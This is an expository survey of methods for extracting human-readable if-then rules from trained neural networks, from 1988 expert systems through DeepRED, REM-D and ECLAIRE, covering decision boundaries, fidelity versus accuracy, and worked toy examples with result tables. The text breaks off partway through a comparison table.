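# Extracting human-readable rules from the decision boundaries of deep neural networks

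## Rules, decision boundaries and how an extracted rule is judged

Rule extraction means describing a trained neural network by conditions that a person can read. A neural network turns one set of numbers, such as the pixels of a photograph or the entries in a medical record, into another through layers of simple arithmetic. Training sets the weights in that arithmetic, often millions of them. Anyone who has the file can read every weight but will learn almost nothing from them about which inputs lead to which outputs. An extracted rule describes that relationship directly, for instance "if income is above 50,000 and debt is below 10,000, then approve". The earliest method dates from 1988. In *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks*, El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023) collected 89 papers on the subject and found that most of the methods suit networks with few layers.

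The aim of rule extraction is to describe the whole network, or at least how it behaves over a large region of its inputs. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva observe in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) that most explanation methods deal with one input at a time.

### From scores to boundaries

A classifying network assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. It computes one number per class, called the class's logit, and outputs the class with the largest logit. Many networks also apply the softmax function, which turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so it never changes which class scores highest.

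As an input gradually changes, its logits change too, and a different class may come to have the highest one. The decision boundary between classes i and j is the set of inputs where the logits of i and j are equal and no other class has a higher one. Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026), in *Dynamics to decision*, note that a tie between two classes below a third is not an active boundary, because the output is the same on both sides of it. The boundary of the whole network is the union of these pairwise boundaries. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, instead define the boundary between i and j as the set of inputs where an arbitrarily small change can switch the output from one class to the other. The two definitions differ only in unusual cases, such as when two logits are equal across a whole region of inputs.

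A small example shows how boundaries become rules. Take a network with two input features, x₁ and x₂, and three classes. The logit of class A is x₁, the logit of class B is x₂, and the logit of class C is always 1. At the input (3, 2) the logits are 3, 2 and 1, so the output is A. The three boundaries are:

- between A and B, the points where x₁ = x₂ and both are at least 1;
- between A and C, the points where x₁ = 1 and x₂ is at most 1;
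- between B and C, the points where x₂ = 1 and x₁ is at most 1.

Each of these is a half-line starting at (1, 1), where the three logits are equal. A and B also tie at (0.5, 0.5), but C has the highest logit there, 1, so crossing the line x₁ = x₂ at that point does not change the predicted class.

The output is A when A's logit is larger than both of the others, which gives the rule "if x₁ > x₂ and x₁ > 1, then A". The condition x₁ > 1 is axis-aligned because it compares one feature with a threshold, so its boundary is parallel to an axis of the plot. The condition x₁ > x₂ is oblique because it compares a weighted sum of features, x₁ − x₂ (with weights 1 and −1), with a threshold of 0, so its boundary is slanted.

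With two features, the edge of a condition is a line, and with three it is a plane. In general it is a hyperplane, the set of inputs where a weighted sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … equals a fixed number. A hyperplane divides the input space in two, and a condition selects one side. The inputs that meet several such conditions at once form a convex polytope, a region bordered by hyperplanes, with no dents or holes. The class A wedge is a convex polytope, although it extends without limit.

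The example is simpler than any useful network because its logits are straight-line functions of the input. Real networks apply nonlinear functions between layers, very often the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Suppose C's logit were 1 + ReLU(x₂) instead of 1. Class B would then never have the highest logit, and the boundary between A and C would be x₁ = 1 where x₂ is negative and x₁ = 1 + x₂ where x₂ is positive. Class A would still fill a convex polytope, but class C's region would not be convex, and describing it exactly would take two rules. A large ReLU network has a vast number of such linear pieces, each with its own flat stretch of boundary.

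Photographs pose a further difficulty because their features are pixels, and a threshold on one pixel means very little. Lam, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Representative Interpretations on Convolutional Neural Networks*, therefore looked for boundaries partway through the network. They divided convolutional networks, a standard design for images, into two parts. The convolutional layers, ψ, turn a photograph into a feature map, which is a grid of numbers. The remaining layers, G, turn the feature map into logits, so the logits for an image x are G(ψ(x)). The hyperplanes and polytopes then lie in the space of feature maps, and a polytope covers an image if the image's feature map falls inside it. The rule still has the form "if these weighted sums exceed these thresholds, then this class", but the sums are over feature-map values that people can't interpret directly, so a person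 also needs a picture of what each condition responds to.

### The forms a rule can take

Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, writes a rule as φ(x) ⇒ ψ(N(x)), meaning that if the input x meets the condition φ, the network's output N(x) meets the condition ψ. A single exception anywhere in the input space makes such a rule false, and checking whether one exists is computationally very hard in the worst case. Many published rules are looser and hold for most of the inputs they cover.

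Axis-aligned rules are the easiest to read because every condition mentions one feature. However, each rule can only enclose a box, so a set of them has to approximate a slanted boundary with a staircase, as Murthy, Kasif and Salzberg pointed out in *A System for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees* in 1994. Take the boundary between A and B above, on the square where both features run from 1 to 2. Ten axis-aligned rules that follow the diagonal in equal steps put 2.5 percent of the square on the wrong side. Reducing the error to 1 percent takes 25 rules, while one oblique condition matches the boundary exactly.

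Oblique rules are not necessarily better, however. Murthy and colleagues conceded that a tree with fewer oblique tests may hold more information in total, since each test is more complex, and a person can't take in a weighted sum of forty features at a glance. Oblique conditions are also much harder to search for. An axis-aligned condition can split n data points with d features in at most n·d different ways. For oblique conditions, the upper limit is 2^d times the number of ways to choose d points from n. With 100 points and 10 features, the limits are 1,000 for axis-aligned conditions and roughly 18 quadrillion for oblique ones.

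An M-of-N rule has a condition of the form "at least M of these N conditions". Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995), give the example "2 of {a, not b, c}", which is short for "a and not b, or a and c, or not b and c". The number of combinations grows quickly with longer lists, and "at least 5 of these 10" stands for 252 of them. The form suits neural networks because a unit that adds up evidence and compares the total with a threshold works much like counting how many conditions hold. In Wurm's scheme, axis-aligned rules are a special case of oblique rules, which are M-of-N rules with a single condition.

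Several rules can be arranged in an ordered list, a chain of "if" and "else if" in which the first rule whose conditions hold determines the class. The three-class network can be written this way: if x₁ > x₂ and x₁ > 1, then A; else if x₂ > 1, then B; else C. Because of the order, the rule for B needs only one condition, but it is false when read alone, since at (3, 2) x₂ exceeds 1 and the output is A. A reader of the twentieth rule in a list therefore has to remember that the previous nineteen did not hold.

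Unordered rules, called a decision set, avoid this, but two rules may assign different classes to the same input. Siala and colleagues give a toy example in which one rule assigns class 1 to blue items with weight above 80 and size other than 140, subject to conditions on salary and age. Another assigns class 0 when size is above 120 and weight is below 85. A blue item of size 130 and weight 82 can meet both rules. Siala and colleagues found that well-known rule-learning tools produce sets with such conflicts. A decision set also needs a default class for inputs that meet no rule, and a way to break ties.

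A decision tree has neither problem, because every input follows exactly one path from the first test to an answer. For the three-class network, the tree first tests whether x₁ > x₂. If so, it tests whether x₁ > 1 and ends in A or C; if not, it tests whether x₂ > 1 and ends in B or C. Each path is a rule, so the tree needs two rules for class C, although the single rule "x₁ < 1 and x₂ < 1" would describe it.

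### Fidelity, accuracy, coverage and size

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the rules give the same class as the network. Accuracy is the share on which they give the correct class. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, puts the two side by side. Let f_R(x) be the class from the rules, f_N(x) the class from the network and h(x) the true class:

fidelity = 1 − Prob(f_R(x) ≠ f_N(x))

accuracy = 1 − Prob(f_R(x) ≠ h(x))

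The two numbers differ only in the comparison they make, but they can be far apart. In this invented example, a network screens 100 patients for an illness, and someone has extracted rules from it.

| Patients | True state | Network's output | Rules' output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | healthy | healthy | healthy |
| 37 | ill | healthy | healthy |
| 3 | ill | healthy | ill |
| 2 | ill | ill | healthy |

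The rules match the network on 95 of the 100 patients, so their fidelity is 95 percent. However, the network is right about only 60 patients and misses 40 of the 42 who are ill, and the rules are right about only 61. The rules describe the network well, but the network is inaccurate, so a doctor who relied on them because of their fidelity would be making a serious mistake. In general, the accuracy of the rules can differ from the network's by at most the share of inputs on which they disagree, which here is 5 percentage points.

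The three patients in the third row illustrate what Zhou calls the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. Wherever the network is wrong, rules can either copy the error and lose accuracy or correct it and lose fidelity. Changing the rules to match the network on those three patients would raise fidelity to 98 percent and lower accuracy to 58 percent. At 100 percent fidelity, the rules' accuracy has to equal the network's. Zhou recommends ignoring fidelity when the goal is a readable replacement for the network, and ignoring accuracy when the goal is to understand the network. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, adds that if the aim is understanding, rules that outperform the network are a bad result, because they can hide its limitations. That seems right, and it makes fidelity the main measure for most of the work on extraction.

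A copy with high fidelity can also miss what made the network worth using. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear formula to the network's predictions. The formula accounted for 92 percent of the variation in those predictions. Against the true costs, it scored 0.67 on the usual scale, where 1 is perfect, while the network scored 0.87 and a linear formula fitted directly to the data scored 0.78. The 5-point argument above does not apply here because the task was to predict a number, but what the network had learned beyond a linear relationship was largely in the 8 percent of variation that the copy missed.

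Measured fidelity also depends on the inputs used to measure it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes complete fidelity, or agreement over the whole input space, from empirical fidelity on a finite set of points. Suppose someone extracts the rule "if x₁ exceeds 1, then A" from the three-class network. The rule makes no errors on test inputs where x₂ stays below 1, but when inputs are spread evenly over the square from 0 to 2, it gives the wrong class for a quarter of those it covers.

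The same thing happens at full scale. *AtomEx* (2026) imitates vision transformers, a type of image network, with scorecards that add up whole-number points. The scorecards matched the network well at telling a class from the rest of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but when tested on the most similar classes, they accepted many pictures that the network had rejected. Random test images mostly lie far from the boundary, where agreement is easy. Lee and colleagues, who study how to split networks into components, therefore measure disagreement only on inputs within a fixed distance of the boundary. Measuring the fidelity of rules this way would also be a stricter test.

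Coverage is the number or share of inputs that meet the conditions of at least one rule. On the same square, the correct rule for class A covers 37.5 percent of the inputs and agrees with the network on all of them. Its fidelity is 100 percent if only covered inputs count and 37.5 percent if the rest count as failures. Adding a default, "otherwise C", raises fidelity over the whole square to 62.5 percent. A fidelity score is therefore hard to interpret without the coverage.

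There is no good way to measure readability directly, so researchers use size instead. They usually count the rules and the conditions in each rule, and the choice of count can reverse a comparison. Craven and Shavlik compared two programs that learn decision trees, using the task of recognising protein-coding stretches of DNA. One program used M-of-N tests and built trees with 66 questions on average, while the other tested one feature at a time and averaged 155. But the M-of-N trees contained 455 feature values for a reader to look at, against 155 in the other trees.

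## Rules from small networks, 1988 to 2001

Much of the early interest in rule extraction came from people who built expert systems, programs that reach conclusions by applying rules from human specialists. An expert system can show its user the rules behind a conclusion. *The Structure of the MYCIN System* describes a separate Explanation Program that did this in MYCIN, which advised physicians on infectious diseases in the 1970s. Neural networks learned from examples, so specialists didn't have to write rules, but a trained network had no comparable rules to show a physician.

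Stephen Gallant's connectionist expert systems, published in 1988, used a network as the knowledge base and explained its conclusions with if-then rules. The network was stored as a matrix of whole-number weights, which a program could learn from examples. The matrix contained no rules, so the system constructed one when a user asked for the reason for a conclusion. It listed the known inputs that had pushed a unit towards its value, starting with the largest weight, until their combined weight exceeded that of all the others. Each rule justified one conclusion in one case, whereas most later methods aimed to describe the whole network.

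### Searching for combinations that switch a unit on

Networks of this period usually had a single layer of hidden units between the inputs and the outputs. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, subtracts a threshold and passes the result, z, through the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The KT algorithm in *Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets* (Fu, 1991) treats each unit as a switch that is on when the weighted sum exceeds the threshold, and searches for combinations of inputs that guarantee the unit is on or off.

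Suppose a hidden unit has seven inputs, a to g, each either 0 or 1. The weights are 5.2, 5.0, 5.0 and 4.9 for a to d, and 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0 for e to g. The threshold is 15. The weights of a, b and c add up to 15.2, which gives the rule "if a and b and c, then on". Replacing either b or c with d gives 15.1, which is also enough. The weights of b, c and d add up to only 14.9, so these inputs need e, f or g as well, which adds three longer rules. Together, the six rules describe exactly when the unit is on. KT also finds disconfirming rules. For example, if a and b are both 0, the other inputs contribute at most 13.2, so the unit must be off.

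*Explanation from Neural Networks*, Corbett-Clark's 1998 Oxford doctoral thesis, describes the rest of the procedure. KT finds rules for the output units in the same way, expressed in terms of hidden units. It then replaces the hidden units with their own rules until only input features remain, and drops conditions as long as the rules stay accurate on the training data. Fu compared KT with C4.5, a standard program that learns decision trees directly from data. KT was more accurate at classifying iris flowers, where it needed five rules, and equally accurate on hepatitis and thyroid disease.

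Treating units as switches is an approximation. In the example, a sum of 15.1 gives a sigmoid output of about 0.52, far from fully on. Fu tried to avoid such cases by starting training with large weights, which push outputs towards 0 or 1. The size of the search is harder to avoid. Seven inputs have 128 possible combinations and twenty have more than a million, so every practical version must limit the search. Saito and Nakano, who published a similar method in 1988, allowed at most four conditions per rule and still extracted more than 400 rules for one of a network's 23 outputs.

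### Replacing a list of rules with a count

In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) noticed that the many rules from such searches often repeated one pattern, in which any few of a group of similar inputs were enough. Their method searches for that pattern directly and expresses it as an M-of-N rule. It works as follows on the seven-input unit.

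1. It groups similar weights by repeatedly merging the two closest clusters, until no two are closer than 0.25. Here a to d form one cluster and e to g another.
2. It replaces each weight with its cluster's average, 5.025 for a to d and 1.1 for e to g.
3. It drops clusters that cannot affect the result. Two of the strong inputs contribute 10.05, and all the weak ones together add only 3.3, which is still below 15. Three strong inputs give 15.075 without any help. The weak cluster never matters, so it goes. The method also drops any cluster that makes no difference on the training examples.
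4. It freezes the weights and retrains the thresholds, to repair errors from the previous steps. Suppose that the threshold stays at 15.
5. It writes the unit as a weighted rule: on if 5.025 times the number of true inputs among a, b, c and d exceeds 15.
6. It removes the arithmetic where it can, which leaves "3 of {a, b, c, d}".

One short rule has replaced six, but it is wrong for one of the 128 possible inputs. When b, c and d are 1 and everything else is 0, the rule gives "on", although the original sum is 14.9 and the unit is off.

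Step 6 sometimes produces several rules instead of a single count. In one of Towell and Shavlik's examples, a unit has four inputs of weight 5.1, three of weight 3.5 and a threshold of 10. It becomes three rules, which require two inputs from the first group, one from the first and two from the second, or all three from the second. If a unit would need more than five such rules, the method leaves it in weighted form.

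Towell and Shavlik applied the method to networks built from a specialist's approximate rules, with one unit for each concept in the rules. They assumed that training would adjust the weights without changing what each unit stood for, which let them name the extracted rules. One task was to recognise promoters, stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene starts, from 57 consecutive DNA letters. The textbook rules were so strict that they accepted none of the 53 promoters in the data. After training, the M-of-N rules matched the network on 99 percent of the training examples, compared with 87 percent for rules from a search much like Fu's. On a second DNA task, the figures were 93 and 86 percent.

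The rule sets differed more in size. The search produced 322 promoter rules with 1,582 conditions, while the M-of-N method described a network with 3,000 links in nine rules. Several of the nine still contain weighted sums, and Towell and Shavlik called them "somewhat murky". But they were readable enough to show that the network had learned to ignore the part of the textbook theory about the twist of the DNA helix.

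The M-of-N rules for the second task were also slightly more accurate on new examples than the network. Towell and Shavlik attribute this to dropping weak links, which removes accidental patterns the network learned from its training data. This is a case of the fidelity-accuracy dilemma, since the rules gain accuracy by departing from the network.

### Proving a rule with intervals

*Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (Thrun, 1995) uses validity interval analysis to guarantee that extracted rules are true of the network. The method gives every unit a range that its output must lie in and narrows the ranges step by step.

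To test the rule "if the inputs lie in this box, then class C", the analysis restricts the inputs to the box and the output to values that mean "not C", then checks for a contradiction. Working forwards, it calculates the lowest and highest sums that each unit can receive, given the ranges in the layer before. Working backwards, it uses each unit's range to narrow the ranges of the units that feed it. Both calculations use linear programming, a method for finding the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints. If any range becomes empty, no input in the box can lead to "not C", so the rule holds.

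Suppose the inputs to the seven-input unit can now take any value from 0 to 1, and the rule to be proved is "if a, b and c are all at least 0.99, then on". When the rule's condition holds, the lowest possible sum is 0.99 × 15.2 = 15.048. This contradicts the assumption that the unit is off, which proves the rule. With 0.98 instead, the sum can fall to 14.896 and the proof fails. Thrun generated rules this way, starting from one set of input values, the seed, and enlarging the box around it as long as the proof succeeded.

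The analysis never accepts a false rule, but it can reject a true one. It treats each layer of weights separately, so it may allow combinations of hidden values that no input can produce. Modern solvers can analyze all the layers at once.

Thrun tested the method on a network with five hidden units that modelled a robot arm with five joints. The rules had to separate safe joint positions from those that would drive the arm into its table. One simple rule classed a position as safe if the second joint's angle was at most 90.5 degrees and the third's was at most 27.3 degrees. It covered 17.1 percent of all positions. Adding more rules increased coverage slowly. Ten rules covered 30.2 percent, 1,000 covered 61.6 percent and 10,000 covered 84.4 percent. Seeds near the boundary produced tiny boxes, and Thrun pointed out that no finite number of boxes could fill the space up to a curved boundary.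 He wrote that "neural networks are their own best description" and doubted that arbitrary networks would ever have rule sets that were both accurate and compact.

### Growing a tree by querying the network

TREPAN, Craven and Shavlik's method, runs the network on many inputs and grows a decision tree that reproduces the outputs, without using the network's weights. An ordinary tree-learning program runs short of data as the tree gets deeper, because each question divides the remaining examples. For a point deep in the tree, TREPAN generates more inputs that satisfy all the conditions on the path to that point, and labels them by running the network. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, it used at least 1,000 examples to choose each question.

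To choose a question, TREPAN finds the best test on a single feature and then tries to improve it by adding conditions, which turns it into an M-of-N test. It decides where to extend the tree by computing, for each open branch n,

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach(n) is the share of inputs that arrive there. A branch that receives 40 percent of inputs with 90 percent fidelity scores 0.04. One that receives 10 percent with 50 percent fidelity scores 0.05, so TREPAN extends it first. A branch ends when nearly all the inputs that reach it get the same class, and the whole tree stops at a size the user sets, here 15 questions.

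Craven and Shavlik measured accuracy and fidelity on examples that they had kept out of training:

| Task | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Questions, TREPAN | Questions, C4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% | 11.8 | 17.5 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% | 9.2 | 11.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% | 10.0 | 155.0 |
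| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% | 11.2 | 20.1 |

On every task, the tree grown from the network was more accurate than the tree C4.5 grew from the data, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. Extraction therefore kept part of the network's advantage in accuracy. The promoter tree was correct more often than it agreed with the network, so it is better as a classifier than as a description of the network. TREPAN's heart disease tree, however, is larger than C4.5's when size is measured in feature values (20.8 against 17.5) instead of questions.

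TREPAN works with any classifier that a computer can run, but it relies on artificial inputs. It draws each feature's value separately from the training data, so it can create combinations that never occur in practice and use queries to reproduce the network's behaviour on them.

### The 1995 taxonomy

By 1995 there were enough methods for Robert Andrews, Joachim Diederich and Alan Tickle to publish a survey with a scheme for comparing them. It has five criteria:

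- the expressive power of the rules, meaning the form they take;
- translucency, or how far the method looks inside the network;
- the quality of the rules, which covers accuracy, fidelity, comprehensibility and consistency (whether networks trained separately on the same task yield rules that classify new inputs alike);
- the computational cost;
- portability, or whether the method needs a special kind of network or training.

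Translucency became the usual way to sort methods. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) summarises the three categories: decompositional methods generate rules from the network's parameters, pedagogical methods generate them from its behaviour, and eclectic methods mix the two. KT is clearly decompositional and TREPAN clearly pedagogical.

Sources disagree on how to classify the other two methods. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction* counts the M-of-N method as decompositional, while Zilke, in *Extracting Rules from Deep Neural Networks*, lists it as eclectic. Validity interval analysis uses every weight, but Zilke lists it as pedagogical, presumably because its rules connect inputs directly to outputs. Corbett-Clark puts it in a separate category, "functional".

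A method's assumptions about the network seem more informative than its category. KT and the M-of-N method replace sigmoid units with switches, and Corbett-Clark objected that this changes the network by an unknown amount. A network of sigmoid units can compute some logical functions that a network of switches with the same layout cannot. Thrun's method keeps the sigmoids, and TREPAN makes no assumptions about the units.

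### CRED

Makoto Sato and Hiroshi Tsukimoto published CRED ("continuous/discrete rule extractor via decision tree induction") in 2001. It is decompositional but doesn't treat hidden units as simply on or off. It uses decision trees in two steps, the first of which grows a tree that predicts the network's output from the values of its hidden units. One path might be "if h₁ ≤ 0.3 and h₂ > 0.5, then A". The tree-learning program chooses the thresholds, so a hidden unit can have several meaningful levels.

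In the second step, CRED grows another tree for each of these conditions, such as h₂ > 0.5, to predict from the input features whether the condition holds. It then substitutes the second set of rules into the first. If three input rules lead to h₁ ≤ 0.3 and four lead to h₂ > 0.5, the path above becomes twelve rules, so the result needs simplifying. Because trees can split a continuous feature at any point, CRED, unlike KT, does not need to cut it into categories beforehand. The procedure extends naturally to more layers, and Zilke's DeepRED later applied it to deep networks.

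### Boxes and slanted boundaries

A weakness of CRED's second step is that it uses axis-aligned rules to approximate a boundary that is usually slanted. The sigmoid always rises with the weighted sum of the inputs, so h₂ > 0.5 holds exactly when that sum exceeds a threshold, which makes the boundary a hyperplane.

Corbett-Clark argued in 1998 that axis-aligned rules are intrinsically poor at describing the boundaries of neural networks, and calculated how poorly they describe the region where d features are all positive and add up to less than 1. The region has a volume of 1/d!. The largest axis-aligned box inside it has sides of length 1/d and a volume of 1/d^d. A single axis-aligned rule can therefore cover at most d!/d^d of the region, which is half with two features, 9 percent with four, 0.04 percent with ten and about one part in 43 million with twenty.

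Results from other methods fit this pattern, including Thrun's 10,000 boxes. Corbett-Clark cites a method by Filer and Austin that needed 947 boxes to reach 88 percent accuracy on a task with only two features, where the network reached 96 percent.

The calculation assumes that every feature matters equally to the boundary. If only two of twenty features matter, a rule can leave the other eighteen unrestricted and still cover half of the region. This is why Thrun's two-condition rule could cover so much of the robot's space. The calculation also assumes that the rule stays entirely on one side of the boundary. In a two-feature example from Corbett-Clark, four axis-aligned rules covered 64 percent of the data when they had to stay on one side and 85 percent when they did not, but they then classified some of the additional inputs differently from the network.

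Corbett-Clark preferred to change the shape of the rules. His "city-block" rule applies when an input is close enough to a typical example μ:

|x₁ − μ₁|/u₁ + |x₂ − μ₂|/u₂ + … ≤ 1

where each u sets how much a difference in that feature counts. The region is a diamond, which can lie flat against a slanted boundary and cover the whole corner in the calculation above. Four such rules covered 94 percent of the data in the two-feature example, without crossing the boundary. To use one, a reader has to add up a contribution from every feature, where a box needs only separate comparisons.

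Rudy Setiono and Huan Liu's NeuroLinear, published in 1997, solved this more directly by writing the hidden units' hyperplanes into the rules. It trains a network with one hidden layer and removes as many links as it can without losing much accuracy. Next it divides each hidden unit's output into a few intervals and finds rules that lead from these intervals to classes. Finally it converts each interval into a condition on the unit's weighted sum. If a unit computes tanh(x₁ − x₂), where tanh is a function like the sigmoid that runs from −1 to 1, then "output above 0" becomes "x₁ > x₂", a single oblique condition that replaces the staircase of boxes.

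Removing links keeps such conditions readable, since each remaining link adds a term to a weighted sum. Corbett-Clark reports that pruning in a related method of Setiono's reduced one network from 1,220 weights to 16 and another from 186 to 15. The conversion to oblique conditions relies on the network having a single hidden layer. Units in a second hidden layer add up the curved outputs of the first, so their boundaries are generally not flat in the space of inputs.

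## Rules passed down through the layers of deep networks, 2016 to 2026

CRED works back from a network's output to its single hidden layer, and from there to the input features. In *DeepRED*, Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen (2016) extended CRED to deep networks by adding a step for each additional layer. As far as they knew, nobody had tested a rule-extraction method on a deep network before.

### DeepRED and the growth of rules

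DeepRED deals with one class at a time. For class A, it works as follows.

1. It runs the training inputs through the network and records the value of every hidden unit.
2. It uses C4.5 to grow a decision tree that predicts, from the values in the last hidden layer, whether the network's output is A. Each path that ends in "A" is a rule.
3. It lists the different conditions in these rules. For each condition, it labels every training input by whether the condition holds, and grows a tree that predicts the label from the values in the layer before.
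4. It repeats step 3 for the conditions in the new rules until it reaches the input features.
5. Starting from the output, it replaces each condition with the rules found for it, one layer at a time. After each replacement, it deletes rules that contradict themselves and conditions that another condition makes unnecessary.

Step 5 is where the trouble starts. Take a network with two hidden layers of two units each, h₁ and h₂ followed by g₁ and g₂. Suppose that step 2 finds a single rule, "if g₁ > 0.5 and g₂ ≤ 0.3, then A", and that step 3 finds two rules for each condition:

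- g₁ > 0.5 holds if h₁ > 0.6, or if h₁ ≤ 0.6 and h₂ > 0.7;
- g₂ ≤ 0.3 holds if h₁ ≤ 0.4, or if h₁ > 0.4 and h₂ > 0.2.

Either rule for g₁ can go with either rule for g₂, which makes four combinations. One of them requires h₁ to be above 0.6 and also at most 0.4, so DeepRED deletes it. The other three become shorter once the unnecessary conditions are gone:

- if h₁ > 0.6 and h₂ > 0.2, then A;
- if h₁ ≤ 0.4 and h₂ > 0.7, then A;
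- if h₁ > 0.4 and h₁ ≤ 0.6 and h₂ > 0.7, then A.

The same thing happens at the input. If each condition has three rules in terms of the input features, the first two rules become 3 × 3 = 9 rules each and the last becomes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, for a total of 45.

If a rule has y conditions and each condition has z replacements, the rule turns into z^y rules. The replacements usually have several conditions themselves, so y grows from layer to layer. For example, if every condition has three replacements with two conditions each, a rule with two conditions becomes 729 rules in a network with two hidden layers and about 4.8 million in a network with three. Deletion reduces these numbers, but only after the program has generated the combinations.

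Zilke and colleagues tried DeepRED on five small networks with various settings. Of 141 runs, 65 ended without a result, 54 because they needed more than 10 gigabytes of memory and 11 because they took more than 24 hours. The largest network distinguished handwritten 1s from other digits, using 784 pixels and hidden layers of 10 and 5 units. Only 4 of its 21 runs succeeded, all after a preliminary step had removed unimportant pixels.

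For comparison, Zilke and colleagues fitted a C4.5 tree directly to the network's inputs and outputs. DeepRED did better on an artificial task that required comparing continuous features with each other, which axis-aligned trees handle badly. The C4.5 tree did much better on a similar task that compared only two features, one with three possible values and the other with five.

DeepRED's most striking success was on parity, the task of telling whether an odd number of eight binary inputs are 1. Given 150 of the 256 possible input combinations, it extracted rules that matched the network on all the others, while the single tree did no better than guessing. The rule set was long, because parity needs 128 rules with eight conditions each.

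Zilke and colleagues had built this network by hand to compute the parity of pairs of inputs, then of pairs of pairs. In a version with four inputs, the examples 0011, 1101, 1000 and 0110 contain every combination of the first two digits, of the last two digits and of the two intermediate results. These four examples are therefore enough to grow a correct tree at each layer, whereas a single tree from inputs to output would need all 16 input combinations.

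### REM-D and breast cancer

Shams, Dimanov and colleagues (2021) made the procedure more efficient in *REM*. DeepRED grows all its trees before it substitutes anything, whereas their version, REM-D, substitutes and deletes after each layer, then grows trees only for the conditions that remain. REM-D also uses C5.0, the faster successor of C4.5. To classify an input, it counts how many rules for each class the input satisfies and picks the class with the most. Its worst case is still exponential in both the number of layers and the number of conditions per rule.

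Shams and colleagues tested REM-D on METABRIC, a dataset of 1,980 breast cancer patients. They trained two networks, with hidden layers of 128 and 16 units, on the activity of about 1,000 genes. One network predicted whether a tumour was ER-positive, which helps doctors decide on hormone therapy. The rules matched the network's predictions for 92.6 percent of patients and were 92.1 percent accurate, compared with 95.7 percent for the network. The other network distinguished ductal from lobular tumours. Its rules matched its predictions for 88.4 percent of patients and were 88.6 percent accurate, compared with 88.2 percent for the network. The median rule sets contained 103 and 137 rules, with four or five conditions per rule, and took less than two and a half minutes to extract.

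A single rule that always answers "ductal" would be more accurate than the second network or its rules. It would be right 91.3 percent of the time, because 1,547 of the 1,694 patients had ductal tumours. Plain accuracy is a poor measure here, however, because Shams and colleagues weighted the classes in training, which makes errors on the rare class count more.

A reader can still learn something about the network by counting the conditions in the 137 rules, without studying each rule. The gene CDH1 appeared more often than any other. Every ductal rule that mentioned it required its activity to be above a threshold, while almost 80 percent of the lobular rules that mentioned it required its activity to be below one. This agrees with earlier research, which had found low CDH1 activity in lobular tumours.

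### ECLAIRE: one substitution per rule

*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) presents ECLAIRE, a method that avoids the chain of substitutions by relating each hidden layer directly to both the input and the output.

1. It runs the training inputs through the network and records the predicted classes.
2. For each hidden layer separately, it uses C5.0 to learn rules that predict the class from the values in that layer.
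3. It takes each of these rules and labels every training input by whether the rule's conditions all hold. It then learns rules that predict this label from the input features.
4. It adds the input rules that predict "yes" to the final set, with the class of the original rule.
5. To classify an input, it takes a majority vote of the rules that the input satisfies, or a default class if there are none.

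The important difference from DeepRED is in step 3, which replaces all of a rule's conditions at once. In the toy network, ECLAIRE would treat "g₁ > 0.5 and g₂ ≤ 0.3" as one yes-or-no question. If a tree answers it with three input rules, the result is three rules, where DeepRED produced 45. If the first hidden layer also has three rules, each replaced by three input rules, the total is 12. The total stays smaller because rule counts add across rules and layers in ECLAIRE, whereas they multiply in DeepRED.

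This is also why ECLAIRE runs in polynomial time. A tree grown from N examples has at most N leaves, so each hidden layer has at most N rules, and ECLAIRE grows one more tree for each rule. With d hidden layers, it grows at most d(N + 1) trees. C5.0 takes time proportional to N²m to grow a tree from m features, so the total time is at most proportional to dN³m, which is linear in the number of layers but cubic in the number of examples.

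Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks:

| Task | What the network predicts | Examples | Features | Units in hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | whether exactly one of the first two features rounds to 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 64, 32, 16 |
| ER status | ER-positive or ER-negative tumour | 1,980 | 1,000 | 128, 16 |
| Tumour type | ductal or lobular tumour | 1,695 | 1,004 | 128, 16 |
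| MAGIC | gamma ray or background radiation | 19,020 | 10 | 64, 32, 16 |
| MiniBooNE | electron neutrino or background event | 130,065 | 50 | 128, 64, 32, 16, 8 |
| Letters | one of 26 capital letters | 20,000 | 16 | 128, 64 |

They ran DeepRED with C5.0 in place of C4.5, which improved it. Their pedagogical baseline, PedC5.0, uses C5.0 to learn rules directly from the training inputs and the network's outputs. The next table gives fidelity first and accuracy second, in percent:

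| Task | DeepRED | REM-D | ECLAIRE | PedC5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 88.1 / 87.3 | 88.2 / 88.4 | 91.4 / 91.8 | 53.0 / 52.6 |
| ER status | 92.3 / 92.0 | 92.3 / 91.9 | 94.7 / 94.1 | 93.0 / 92.7 |
| Tumour type | 89.3 / 88.9 | 89.4 / 89.4 | 89.4 / 88.9 | 89.3 / 87.9 |
| MAGIC | 81.0 / 78.7 | 81.1 / 78.6 | 87.4 / 84.6 | 85.4 / 82.8 |
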